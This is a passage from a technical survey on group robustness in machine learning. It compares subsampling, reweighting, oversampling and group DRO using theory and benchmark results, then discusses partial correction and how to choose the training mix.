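In the Gaussian case with μ = 4, the shift raises the small class's error rate from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 2,100. Reducing the large class to 100 examples makes the two classes' typical extremes equal, so the boundary is at 0 on average, though it varies by about 0.3 between random subsets.

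Discarding examples doesn't help when the data are uniformly distributed, because even the small class has examples near the edge of the distribution. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, for large classes, the full data give at least as good a boundary as the subset with a probability of roughly 1 in 16 or more.

They attribute the benefit of subsampling to heavy tails, but their theorems cover only distributions that have a hard limit or tails like those of the Gaussian and the exponential, which statisticians usually call light. When tails are truly heavy, as in a Pareto distribution, the largest of n values varies between samples by about as much as its typical size. Two classes with equal numbers of examples could then have very different extremes, so subsampling might not bring the boundary close to the middle.

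When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Each class has a majority group and a minority group, whose centres differ along a misleading feature. If the majority group's extremes reach far enough, its examples surround the minority group. The boundary is then the same as if there were no minority examples, and its tilt makes the classifier use the misleading feature.

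Chaudhuri and colleagues prove this for cases where the difference between the two groups' extremes exceeds the distance between their centres. With 10,000 and 100 Gaussian examples, the proof applies when the centres are less than about 1.4 standard deviations apart. The minority can also lose its influence at larger distances. If the classes are centred at ±4 along the core feature and the groups at ±1.7 along the misleading one, the same geometry raises the minority's error rate from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 800.

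The absolute error rates are low because the classes in the model are well separated. The CelebA networks mislabelled more than half of a group, so extremes alone are unlikely to explain their failure. High dimensionality doesn't fully explain it either, at least for unweighted training. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced a trained network's Waterbirds features from 2,048 to four, retraining the last layer on balanced data still raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89%.

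### Could any method do much better?

The explanations above concern particular ways of training, but Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) ask whether any method could do much better than discarding examples in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*.

Each method is judged by its excess risk on the problem that is hardest for it within some class of problems. Excess risk is the method's expected test error minus that of the best possible classifier. The lowest excess risk that any method can guarantee across the whole class is called the minimax excess risk.

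In their first setting, the two labels are equally common at test time, but one is rarer in training. The only input is a number between 0 and 1. The distribution of inputs for each label has a density that changes gradually, by at most as much as the input itself changes. They prove that

minimax excess risk ≥ 1 / (600 · n_min^(1/3))

where n_min is the number of training examples with the rarer label. The number of majority examples doesn't appear in the bound. Even if we knew the majority's density exactly, we would still need minority examples to find out where the minority's density is higher.

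The cube root matches the earlier estimate of the best bin width for a single feature. If we divide the inputs into about n_min^(1/3) equal intervals, the density can still change by about n_min^(−1/3) within each one. Chance alone changes the number of minority examples in an interval by about the same proportion, so many of these changes in density remain undetected, and guessing them wrongly adds about n_min^(−1/3) to the error.

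A simple method achieves the same rate. It keeps all the minority examples and an equal number of randomly chosen majority examples, divides the inputs into about n_min^(1/3) intervals, and predicts the more common label in each. With 1,000 minority examples, it would use on the order of ten intervals, with about 200 examples in each. Its excess risk is at most a constant times n_min^(−1/3), so halving this bound requires eight times as many minority examples.

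In the second setting, the groups have different inputs, but the same input has the same label probabilities in both. Majority examples can now help with the minority, depending on how much the groups' inputs overlap. Chatterji and colleagues define the overlap as 1 minus the total variation distance, so it is 0 for groups with no inputs in common and 1 for identical groups. If n_maj is the number of majority examples, the lower bound becomes

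1 / (200 · (n_min · (2 − overlap) + n_maj · overlap)^(1/3))

For 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, this gives:

| Overlap | Number inside the cube root | Lower bound, relative to no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 1,190 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 5,150 | 34% |
| 1 | 10,100 | 27% |

The method that discards data has the same guarantee at every overlap because it uses only 200 examples. Its rate is the best possible when there is little overlap, but when there is a lot, the theorem doesn't rule out a better rate for methods that use all the data.

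Minimax optimality concerns only the hardest problems in the class, so a method that uses all the data may do much better on easier ones. For example, if ears and muzzles look the same indoors and outdoors, a network can learn something about outdoor photographs from indoor ones, but the theorem assumes no such structure. Minimax optimality also ignores constant factors. With 1,000 minority examples, the first lower bound is less than 0.02 percentage points, so another method could be several times more accurate without contradicting that bound.

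The theorem also doesn't show that weighting is worse. If we keep all the majority examples in the interval method and weight them so that both labels count equally, it achieves the same rate, because the extra examples can only improve the estimate of the majority's density. The theorem explains why discarding may do little harm, but any argument that discarding is better has to rest on the earlier explanations. The proofs also cover only a single input feature and an interval-based method, not a neural network trained on a subset.

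Chatterji and colleagues checked whether networks depend on minority examples in the same way. They started with 2,500 images of cats and 500 of dogs, and trained networks with importance weighting and early stopping. Adding only dog images raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cat images had little effect and sometimes reduced accuracy. Adding both in the original 5:1 ratio improved accuracy by less than 2 points over adding dog images alone.

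### Which explanation applies when?

| Model and data | Main difficulty with weighting | Is discarding likely to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that can't fit every example | Variance | No, weighting usually makes better use of the data |
| Large model trained with cross-entropy long after it fits every example | The weights lose their effect | Yes, if majority examples determine the boundary or encourage the use of a misleading feature |
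| Large model with early stopping, a strong L2 penalty or only a few passes | The strength of the correction is uncertain | It depends on the settings |
| Any model with large density ratios, small batches and a high learning rate | Unstable steps | Yes, but oversampling, larger batches or a lower learning rate may help as much |
| Groups with little overlap and no known common structure | Too few minority examples for any method | Not necessarily, but it may cost little |

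Oversampling can help distinguish between the explanations in the second and fourth rows. It makes training steadier, as subsampling does, but leaves the maximum-margin boundary unchanged because copies add no new points. If oversampling works as well as discarding, unstable steps were probably the problem. If only discarding helps, and the weighted model fits every training example, the maximum-margin explanation is more likely.

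## What do experiments show about subsampling against reweighting?

Most experiments on this question use the same four data sets, in which each group combines a class with an attribute. The groups in CelebA combine hair colour with sex, and those in Waterbirds combine type of bird with background. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the attribute is whether the comment mentions an identity, such as a religion. In MultiNLI, a model predicts whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing".

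A model can also use the attribute as a shortcut in MultiNLI, because 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others. Balancing the groups by subsampling discards most of each data set. The table uses the group counts from Idrissi and colleagues.

| Data set | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group | Balanced subset | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
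| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | 56 birds on the wrong background | 224 | 95% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | 1,387 blond men | 5,548 | 97% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | 1,521 pairs with a negation where the second sentence follows | 9,126 | 96% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 4 | 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity | 50,924 | 81% |

### Results with known groups

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues tested whether simple balancing could match more elaborate methods. For every method, they ran 50 random combinations of settings, such as learning rates, five times each and picked the best combination by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Their "reweighting" appears below as oversampling.

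*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for text from two sources. Suppose one hospital contributes notes mainly from patients with suspected drug problems. A model may learn to associate that hospital's usual abbreviations with drug abuse, and it will make mistakes once the hospital contributes notes from all its patients. To imitate this, Tan and colleagues made one label four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and reversed the ratio for testing. Because both sources and both labels were equally common overall, each of the two rare combinations of source and label made up 10% of the training data, and a balanced subset could keep at most 40% of it.

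The next table also includes two studies that balance something other than known groups. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to test 20 algorithms on 12 data sets, and the table gives averages for the methods that are given only class labels. Kim and colleagues compared methods for tabular data, and the table gives averages for those that infer clusters.

All scores are worst-group accuracies in percent, with standard deviations between runs where the row describes a single data set.

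| Data | Model | Balanced units | Ordinary training | Subsampling | Oversampling | Loss weighting | Group DRO | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | Groups | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | – | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 5 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | Groups | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | – | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 5 |
| MultiNLI | BERT | Groups | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | – | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 5 |
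| CivilComments | BERT | Groups | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | – | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 5 |
| SHAC (drug abuse in clinical notes) | Transformer | Source and label | 83 ± 3 | 87 ± 2 | 87 ± 2 | – | 84 ± 3 | 5 |
| MIMIC-Location (deaths, from clinical notes) | Transformer | Source and label | 37 ± 6 | 47 ± 5 | 47 ± 4 | – | 36 ± 9 | 5 |
| HateSpeech | Transformer | Source and label | 51 ± 5 | 61 ± 5 | 58 ± 4 | – | 50 ± 5 | 5 |
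| 12 data sets, average (Yang and colleagues) | Image and text networks | Classes | 59.9 | – | 64.3 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 3 |
| 5 tables, average (Kim and colleagues) | Small neural network | Inferred clusters | 44.7 | – | 52.0 | 52.1 | 62.9 | 3 |

Scores from different studies aren't comparable, because the studies define groups and choose settings differently. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, for example, the worst-group accuracy of a fixed model changes with the test mix. That couldn't happen if each combination of source and label were a separate group, so their groups are probably the sources themselves.

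In these studies, balancing known groups raised worst-group accuracy on all seven data sets. Subsampling raised it by 1 to 10 points. Discarding examples and repeating them gave similar results, which differed by at most 3 points and never by more than the larger of the two standard deviations. Tan and colleagues conclude that discarding can be more effective than oversampling, but their evidence comes from HateSpeech, where the difference is only about one standard error.

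Discarding up to 97% of the training data therefore did not measurably worsen performance on the worst group, compared with oversampling. This fits Chatterji and colleagues' experiment, in which extra images of the majority class hardly helped.

Group DRO's results are less consistent. It had the highest average in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, 80.5% against 78.8% for subsampling, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, subsampling averaged about one point higher. Only 7% of MultiNLI's sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing discards too much data just to remove such a minor shortcut. Although group DRO can adjust each group's weight to its current error, it did no better than ordinary training on Tan and colleagues' data.

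None of these seven comparisons is between subsampling and weighting the losses. The strongest evidence on that question is still Sagawa and colleagues' experiment with wide networks, in which the balanced subset did far better than the weights. Yang and colleagues compared loss weights with balanced sampling, but at the level of classes. Sampling scored higher on eight of their data sets and weighting on four, with differences of up to 6 points in either direction.

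### How much depends on tuning

Subsampling and oversampling perform equally well only when both are well tuned. Idrissi and colleagues also looked at models trained without early stopping and with little weight decay, a penalty on large coefficients. The average over the four data sets then fell by 1.5 points to 77.3% with subsampling, and by 12 points to 66.4% with oversampling. With group DRO, it fell by 10.3 points.

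Worst-group accuracy peaked early in training and then declined with oversampling and group DRO, but stayed fairly steady with subsampling. The maximum-margin argument predicts such a difference. These networks all start from pretrained weights, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) revisits this kind of fine-tuning under spurious correlations.

Early-stopped oversampling also resembles subsampling more than it seems to, as Idrissi and colleagues point out. On Waterbirds, their best oversampled models stopped after three passes, each of which drew about 1,200 images from every group. By then, training had used each image in the smallest group about 64 times but had never used about a third of the images in the largest group.

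Subsampling is often said to be cheap, and a pass through the balanced subset took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 33 for oversampling. But the best models also needed different numbers of passes. Multiplying passes by examples gives the amount of training behind each of them:

- On CelebA, subsampling used about 45,000 examples, counting repeats, and oversampling about a million.
- On MultiNLI and CivilComments, subsampling used between a fifth and an eighth as many as oversampling.
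- On Waterbirds, subsampling used 39,000 and oversampling 14,000, because the best subsampled models made 175 passes over their 224 images.

The choice of validation score matters more than the choice of balancing method. If we pick models by average validation accuracy, subsampling scores only 68.4% on Idrissi and colleagues' four data sets, and oversampling 61.2%. Yang and colleagues found that we can pick models well without group labels by choosing the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class. On six data sets, this came within 1.8 points of the best possible choice on average, while picking by overall accuracy lost 15 points.

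Differences in tuning and selection also make the baselines unreliable. On CelebA, ordinary training scored 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, 57.6% in Yang and colleagues' and 40.3% in Sohoni and colleagues'. A new method can look 20 points better than ordinary training because its authors tuned the baseline less, so comparisons are useful mainly within a single study.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on pretraining. It rose consistently when Yang and colleagues replaced the usual pretraining images with larger and more varied collections. The benefit doesn't carry over to every kind of data. On Kim and colleagues' five tables, the pretrained model TabPFN averaged 47.9% without adaptation, only 3 points more than a small network trained from scratch.

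### Balancing classes instead of groups

Discarding examples to balance the classes was a poor way to help the groups in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, although it requires only class labels, which are always available. Class-balanced subsampling averaged 69.6%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training and 76.2% for class-balanced oversampling. On CivilComments, subsampling scored 51.2% and oversampling 67.5%.

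Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random subsampling can miss most of a rare group. This can't be the whole explanation on Waterbirds, where the smallest group belongs to the rarer class and class-balanced subsampling keeps every image in that class. It cuts the other class to the same size, 1,113 images, which leaves less than half of the data for training. About 95% of the birds in each class are still on their usual background, so the background is as useful a shortcut as before.

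The three classes in MultiNLI are almost equally common, so the class-balanced subset contains 99.8% of the training data. Training on that subset nevertheless gives a score 2.7 points lower than ordinary training. Random variation and the choice of settings can evidently produce a difference of this size by themselves. Most of the differences between subsampling and oversampling with known groups are smaller, so they may also be noise.

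In Yang and colleagues' experiments on twelve data sets, class-balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.4 points over ordinary training. Almost all of this gain came from two data sets, CelebA and CheXpert. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.3%. On the other ten data sets, the average gain was 0.4 points, and accuracy fell on four of them.

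### Which kinds of shift does balancing help with?

Yang and colleagues explained this variation by grouping the data sets by the main difference between training and test data. They then split each network into its final layer and the part that computes the features, and balanced the training of one part at a time. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, compared with ordinary training.

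| Main difference | Meaning | Balanced features | Balanced final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with the label in training but not in the test data | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are rarer in training | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rarer in training | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes are absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

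For the first two kinds of shift, ordinary training seems to produce adequate features, but the final layer seems to use them badly. Methods that train a network in the ordinary way and then refit its final layer on balanced data had the best averages in the whole comparison, about 66%. One of them, deep feature reweighting (DFR), scored 89.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. But on Tan and colleagues' three data sets, DFR averaged 60%, compared with 65% for plain subsampling.

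Refitting the final layer doesn't help when the attribute is rare, perhaps because the network never learned the features it would need. If the attribute is absent from the training data, the support condition fails and balancing is impossible, as in the last row of the table.

### Gains in the worst group can cost precision

Among the models that Yang and colleagues trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on a group-balanced test set, but lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct.

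Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. One model detects 50 of these and raises 45 false alarms. Another model, trained on balanced data, detects 80 and raises 180 false alarms.

| | Ordinary training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the sick | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy on the healthy | 95% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.5% | 80% |
| Precision of a positive result | 53% | 31% |

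Worst-group accuracy has risen from 50% to 80%, but more than two thirds of the alarms are now false. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and on the share of test patients who are sick. A balanced training set matches a population in which half of the patients are sick, but in this example only one in ten of the clinic's patients is sick.

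### Decision trees and tables of records

The case for special methods looked weak for a while on tabular data, which makes up much of what organisations hold about people. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular data sets, using more than 340,000 combinations of models and settings. Ensembles of decision trees, such as XGBoost, matched or beat the methods designed for robustness or fairness, both in overall accuracy and in worst-group accuracy. They used an ordinary average loss and needed less tuning and computation. Another method had higher worst-group accuracy on only two of the data sets, and neither difference was statistically significant.

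Gardner and colleagues tested group DRO but not group subsampling. Group DRO needs a model trained by gradient descent, so they had to use neural networks for it. Subsampling changes only the data, so it can also be used with tree-based models. Liu and colleagues tried subsampling with trees on census and traffic data and found no overall gain.

Kim and colleagues' October 2026 results seem to contradict this. On their five tables, XGBoost averaged 46.0% in the worst group, about as low as an ordinary neural network. Group DRO with the true groups reached 71.8%.

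Gardner and colleagues group people only by attributes such as race and sex, while Kim and colleagues group them by each combination of an attribute and the label. Suppose 10% of the women in a data set have high incomes, and a model predicts a low income for every woman. Its accuracy is 90% on women as a whole but 0% on women with high incomes. Trees trained for average accuracy can therefore do well on Gardner and colleagues' groups and badly on Kim and colleagues' groups.

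By the second definition, the training method matters a great deal, but balancing inferred clusters helped only moderately. In the worst group, SPARE, which oversamples small clusters, averaged 52.0%, and BPA, which gives them larger weights, averaged 52.1%. LSR, a 2025 method that weights examples by their estimated density, averaged 51.7%. SPARE's results also varied widely. It raised the score from 42.0% to 57.5% on data about bank customers but lowered it from 57.4% to 51.2% on taxi rides, and on credit-card data its standard deviation over three runs was 15.5 points.

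Loss weighting did even less for TabPFN, a large pretrained model. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it, weighting the classes by inverse frequency raised its worst-group average only from 48.0% to 48.4%.

The paper's own method, DR-TFM, applies group DRO to inferred clusters and adjusts only 8,320 of TabPFN's parameters (0.016%). It averaged 72.6%. Adjusting the same parameters with an ordinary loss gave 47.3%, so the gain came from the objective.

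The gain was smaller on census income data, and sometimes negative. In Massachusetts, TabPFN already reached 77.0% in the worst group, and DR-TFM lowered this to 70.9%. When the researchers trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan, the score fell from 71.9% to 66.4%. Accuracy in that test recovered when they used the true groups, so they suspect the clusters didn't match the groups that mattered in Michigan.

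## Should the training mix match the test mix fully or only in part?

Fully matching the test mix makes the fitted model depend heavily on a few examples from rare groups. A partial correction leaves some mismatch but makes the model less dependent on chance. The better choice depends on how much the groups differ and how many examples the rare group has.

### Two groups and one number

The simplest model predicts the same number for everyone. Suppose the smaller of two groups has n₁ training examples and the larger has n₂. The values to predict have standard deviation σ within each group, and the group means differ by Δ. The model predicts r times the smaller group's average plus (1 − r) times the larger group's average.

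Under squared loss, the best single prediction is the mean of the test population, in which the smaller group has the share p*. The model's excess test loss is its squared distance from that mean, and the expected value of this is

(p* − r)²Δ² + σ²(r²/n₁ + (1 − r)²/n₂)

The first term is the squared bias from using the wrong mix, and the second is the variance from having few examples. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

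r = (p*Δ² + σ²/n₂) / (Δ² + σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Let p be the smaller group's share of the training data, and let v = σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The same formula then becomes

r = (Δ² · p* + v · p) / (Δ² + v)

The best r is therefore an average of the test share and the training share. In the table, p* = 0.5, σ = 1 and Δ = 0.2, and the smaller group makes up 2% of the training data.

| Group sizes | Best r | Error with no correction (r = 0.02) | Error with the best r | Error with full correction (r = 0.5) |
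|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 980 | 0.23 | 0.0102 | 0.0062 | 0.0128 |
| 200 and 9,800 | 0.45 | 0.0093 | 0.0011 | 0.0013 |

With only 20 examples in the smaller group, full correction is worse than no correction. In general, full correction is better exactly when Δ² is greater than v, the variance of the difference between the two groups' averages. In other words, the true difference between the groups must be larger than the standard error of its estimate. The true difference is 0.2 in both rows, while the standard error is 0.23 in the first and 0.07 in the second.

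With subsampling, the best correction is smaller, because raising r also shrinks the data set. If we keep the whole smaller group and discard part of the larger one, the subset has n₁/r examples and the expected error is (p* − r)²Δ² + σ²r/n₁. The best share is then p* − σ²/(2n₁Δ²), or the original share if that is higher. For groups of 200 and 9,800, the best share is 0.44, which leaves 457 examples. For groups of 20 and 980, the formula gives a negative number, so discarding nothing is best.

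In the earlier table of subset sizes, accepting a mismatch wasn't worthwhile, because the classifier's error rates differed by 20 points between bins, far more than their standard errors.

A compromise is necessary only because the model predicts a single number for both groups. If it can distinguish the groups and predict a separate number for each, there is no bias to correct at any r.

### Searching for better weights

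Holstege and colleagues make the same argument for models with many coefficients. Density ratios correct the average loss of a fixed model, but they do not depend on how much the fitted model varies from sample to sample. Holstege and colleagues therefore define the best weights as those that minimize the fitted model's expected test loss, averaged over possible training samples.

They work this out for a linear regression with d features, in which the two groups have the same slopes but different intercepts. When the sample is large, the formula above gives the best weight if v is multiplied by d + 1. With ten features, the best r for groups of 200 and 9,800 falls from 0.45 to 0.22, because the weights correct an error only in the intercept but add noise to all eleven coefficients.

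In real problems we don't know Δ or σ, so Holstege and colleagues search for the weights with a bilevel procedure, in which one optimisation runs inside another:

1. Set aside part of the training data, with group labels, as a validation set.
2. Fit the model to the rest with the current group weights, starting from the density ratios.
3. Calculate the validation loss using the full density ratios, so that it estimates the test loss.
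4. Work out how this loss would change if each group's weight changed slightly.
5. Adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, rescale them to add up to 1, and return to step 2.

After 100 or 200 rounds, they keep the weights that gave the lowest validation loss.

Step 4 doesn't require refitting the model for every group. At the fitted coefficients θ, the gradient of the training loss is zero. The implicit function theorem tells us how far the coefficients must move to keep it at zero when a weight changes:

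change in θ = −H⁻¹ · (change in the gradient)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It is too large to invert for a whole network, so Holstege and colleagues retrain only the last layer.

The density ratios make the validation loss noisy, as they would the training loss. But the search uses the validation loss to set only one weight per group, while training sets a coefficient for every feature, so the search is less prone to overfitting.

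The tests of the procedure used Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-class version of MultiNLI, with every group equally common at test time. For weighting and subsampling, the procedure optimises the average over groups. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs.

| Data set | Method | Average accuracy, standard → optimised | Worst-group accuracy, standard → optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Weighting | 90.9 → 92.0 | 82.6 → 85.4 |
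| Waterbirds | Subsampling | 90.9 → 91.7 | 81.9 → 85.5 |
| CelebA | Weighting | 90.5 → 90.7 | 85.7 → 87.0 |
| CelebA | Subsampling | 89.1 → 89.2 | 87.6 → 83.3 |
| MultiNLI | Weighting | 84.0 → 84.3 | 72.1 → 76.1 |
| MultiNLI | Subsampling | 84.1 → 84.3 | 73.1 → 74.2 |

Average accuracy rose by about a point on Waterbirds, which has the smallest groups, and by less than half a point elsewhere. Worst-group accuracy usually rose by more, although the procedure wasn't designed to raise it. But on CelebA with subsampling, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.3 points, so a mix that is slightly better on average can be clearly worse for one group.

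Holstege and colleagues also optimised the weights directly for the worst group. With group DRO, this raised worst-group accuracy by 4.2 points on Waterbirds and 4.3 on CelebA. With Just Train Twice, worst-group accuracy rose by 5.6 points on Waterbirds but fell by 3.7 on CelebA, where the search did not improve the validation score either. In 12 of the 15 combinations of method and data set, the score that the method optimised improved significantly at the 10% level.

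In experiments on ever smaller fractions of CelebA, weighting benefited most from a partial correction at about 10% of the data. The benefit was smaller at 5%, probably because the validation set had become too small to guide the search. A partial correction is most useful when data are scarce, but scarce data also make it hard to find the right one.

### Shrinking towards the training mix

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, reduce the search to a single number, γ. They give the minority group a total weight of

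λ = (1 − γ) · p* + γ · p

and divide it equally among the group's examples. The rest of the weight goes to the majority. With γ = 0 this is full correction, and with γ = 1 it is ordinary training.

For models with a smooth convex loss and a penalty on large coefficients, they prove an upper bound on the excess test loss. It has the same two terms as the example with one number, and minimising it gives

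γ / (1 − γ) = 4L²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) / G²

Here G measures how differently the two groups would change the coefficients of the best model for the test mix, and L is an upper limit on the influence of any single example. In the example with one number, the same ratio is σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/Δ², so G replaces Δ and 2L replaces σ. Because L describes the worst case while σ describes typical variation, using estimates of L and G in this formula will tend to shrink the weights too far towards the training mix.

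Another way to choose γ is cross-validation. Asiaee and Aryan train a model with each of the 11 values 0, 0.1, ..., 1 and weight each group's held-out loss by its share of the test data. They keep the value with the lowest weighted loss and retrain on all the data.

In their main tests, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (the Adult dataset) or whether a defendant will reoffend (COMPAS). They removed examples so that women in Adult and Black defendants in COMPAS were rare in training but made up half of the test set. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The models are logistic regressions except in the third row.

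| Data set | Minority share in training | No correction | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30% | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| COMPAS | 30% | 66.1 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Adult, XGBoost | 10% | 83.5 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Adult, 200 records | 1% | 81.5 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Adult, 500 records | 1% | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
| Adult, 1,000 records | 1% | 82.3 | 81.8 | 82.4 |

On COMPAS with a minority share of 10%, partial correction raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%, a larger gain than in any row of the table. Full correction came within about 0.3 points of that accuracy.

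Asiaee and Aryan emphasise that partial correction is 0.5 to 1 point better than full correction in the last three rows. But partial correction is at most 0.2 points better than no correction, and with 200 records it is slightly worse. Those 200 records include only two women, so at least one of the three cross-validation folds contains no women. Here, partial correction mainly prevents the damage that full correction would do. With 500 records, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 2.2 points with full correction and 0.5 with partial correction.

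Asiaee and Aryan argue more broadly that a badly weighted baseline can distort fairness research. In one test on Adult, a model that had to approve men and women at equal rates scored 76.2%, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training and 77.5% for partial correction. The fairness rule therefore seems to raise accuracy, but only when compared with the uncorrected baseline. However, that test used 1,000 records with 5% women, and ordinary training scored 82.3% in the last row of the table, where the data had only 1% women. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the test is weak evidence for the argument, although the argument itself is reasonable.

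### When an unequal mix is as good as a balanced one

With more than two groups, many possible mixes do not lie between the training mix and the test mix. Pan and colleagues study four groups that are equally common at test time. Each input has a core feature, which depends on the class, and a second feature, which depends on an attribute such as the background. Both features follow Gaussian distributions, and m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly they separate the two classes and the two attribute values, respectively.

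A linear classifier adds up the core feature, τ times the second feature, and an offset b. Its accuracy in a group is

Φ((m₁ ± τm₂ ± b) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The sign before τ is positive if the attribute agrees with the class, and the sign before b depends on the class. The training mix determines τ and b, because the classifier is the one with the highest accuracy on that mix.

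This model assumes unlimited data, so training on the balanced mix gives the best linear classifier for a balanced test set. No unequal mix can do better, but some can do equally well. Suppose half of the photographs show cats, and 90% of both the cats and the dogs are indoors. The setting then doesn't help predict the animal, so the best classifier has τ = 0 and b = 0, as it would with balanced data. With m₁ = 2, its accuracy is 92.1% in every group. In this model, it matters whether the attribute is associated with the class, not how rare it is. This fits Yang and colleagues' experiments, in which balancing the final layer didn't help when an attribute was merely rare.

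This can save a lot of data. In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, a training set of 9,000 bird images has only 28 in its smallest group. The last row of the table shows the largest subset in which both classes are the same size and have the same share of each background.

| Set | Class A, background 1 | Class A, background 2 | Class B, background 1 | Class B, background 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
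| All images | 1,124 | 28 | 6,404 | 1,444 | 9,000 |
| Balanced subset | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 112 |
| Pan and colleagues' subset | 190 | 28 | 209 | 27 | 454 |
| Largest subset with no association | 1,124 | 28 | 1,124 | 28 | 2,304 |

In Pan and colleagues' subset, background 1 makes up about 87% of class A and 89% of class B, so class and background are almost unassociated. When they instead oversampled the images to nearly the same proportions, worst-group accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 36.6% for oversampling to equal groups. They did not test the subset of 2,304, which has so few images on background 2 that a network might still learn poor features for it.

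With limited data, an unequal mix can be better than a balanced one, because some groups are harder to learn about than others. For a fixed classifier and equal test shares, sampling each group in proportion to the standard deviation of the loss within that group gives the most precise estimate of the classifier's average loss. If the error rates in two groups are 10% and 30%, about 40% of the examples should come from the first group and 60% from the second.

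Pan and colleagues trained networks on 343 mixes to look for such cases. On their synthetic version of Waterbirds, the balanced mix reached 95.3% average accuracy and the best of the other mixes reached about 96.6%. Choosing the best of 343 results on one test set exaggerates the advantage, although repeated runs of the best mix still averaged 96.5%.

### Deciding which examples to collect

Pan and colleagues use the model mainly to decide which examples to collect next. They train one network, measure its accuracy in the four groups, and solve the four accuracy formulas for m₁, m₂, τ and b. They then use the derivative of the average accuracy to find which change in the mix should help most.

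They compared this with moving straight towards balance, adding the same total number of examples each time. After 15 steps, their method had higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 combinations of four data sets and three starting mixes, by 6.5 points on average. However, they chose starting mixes for which the theory predicted a large advantage. They also estimated m₁ and m₂ from accuracies on the test data, whereas a practitioner should use validation data. The method tolerates some error in these estimates, since it still did better overall than balancing when they changed the values by 10%.

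Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, treat the design of the data set as part of the learning procedure. Pan and colleagues describe their approach as fitting scaling laws to trial runs with different mixes, and report that the best mix for a given goal need not be balanced. A scaling law here is a formula that predicts a group's loss from the number of training examples. For illustration, we can write the loss in group g as

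L_g = A/√n_g + B/√n + C

where n_g is the group's own number of examples and n is the total. Examples from other groups reduce only the second term.

Suppose the group has 200 of 10,000 examples, and A = B = 1. Adding 200 examples from the group lowers its loss by 0.021, while adding 10,000 from other groups lowers it by only 0.003. If A is 0.05 instead, the 200 examples lower the loss by only 0.001, and the 10,000 still lower it by 0.003. Data from other groups are therefore most useful when A is small compared with B, which we would expect when the groups share most of the patterns the model has to learn.

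In a formula like this, examples from other groups never hurt the rare group, so discarding them can't help it. This contradicts the benchmark results in which subsampling raised worst-group accuracy. The formula leaves out shortcuts, which a model learns more readily when most of the data support them. A scaling law fitted to data without a strong shortcut may therefore mispredict the effect of subsampling on data with one.

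*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) rejects the common assumption that under-represented groups always benefit from more data. It uses how separable the groups are in the model's internal features to predict how sensitive a group's performance is to the training mix. It warns that noisy group labels and small samples can make separability hard to estimate.

Trial runs take more computation than Pan and colleagues' formula. When Pan and colleagues adapted Rolf and colleagues' approach to choose each change in the mix, every estimate needed five training runs, one for the current mix and one with extra data for each of the four groups. In a test on synthetic Waterbirds, the adapted approach reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 84.2% for the formula. Unlike the formula, trial runs don't depend on the Gaussian model being right.

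### Choosing the mix without the test set

All of these methods need group labels for at least part of the data, but they differ in what else they require.

| Method | Knowledge of the test mix | Other requirements |
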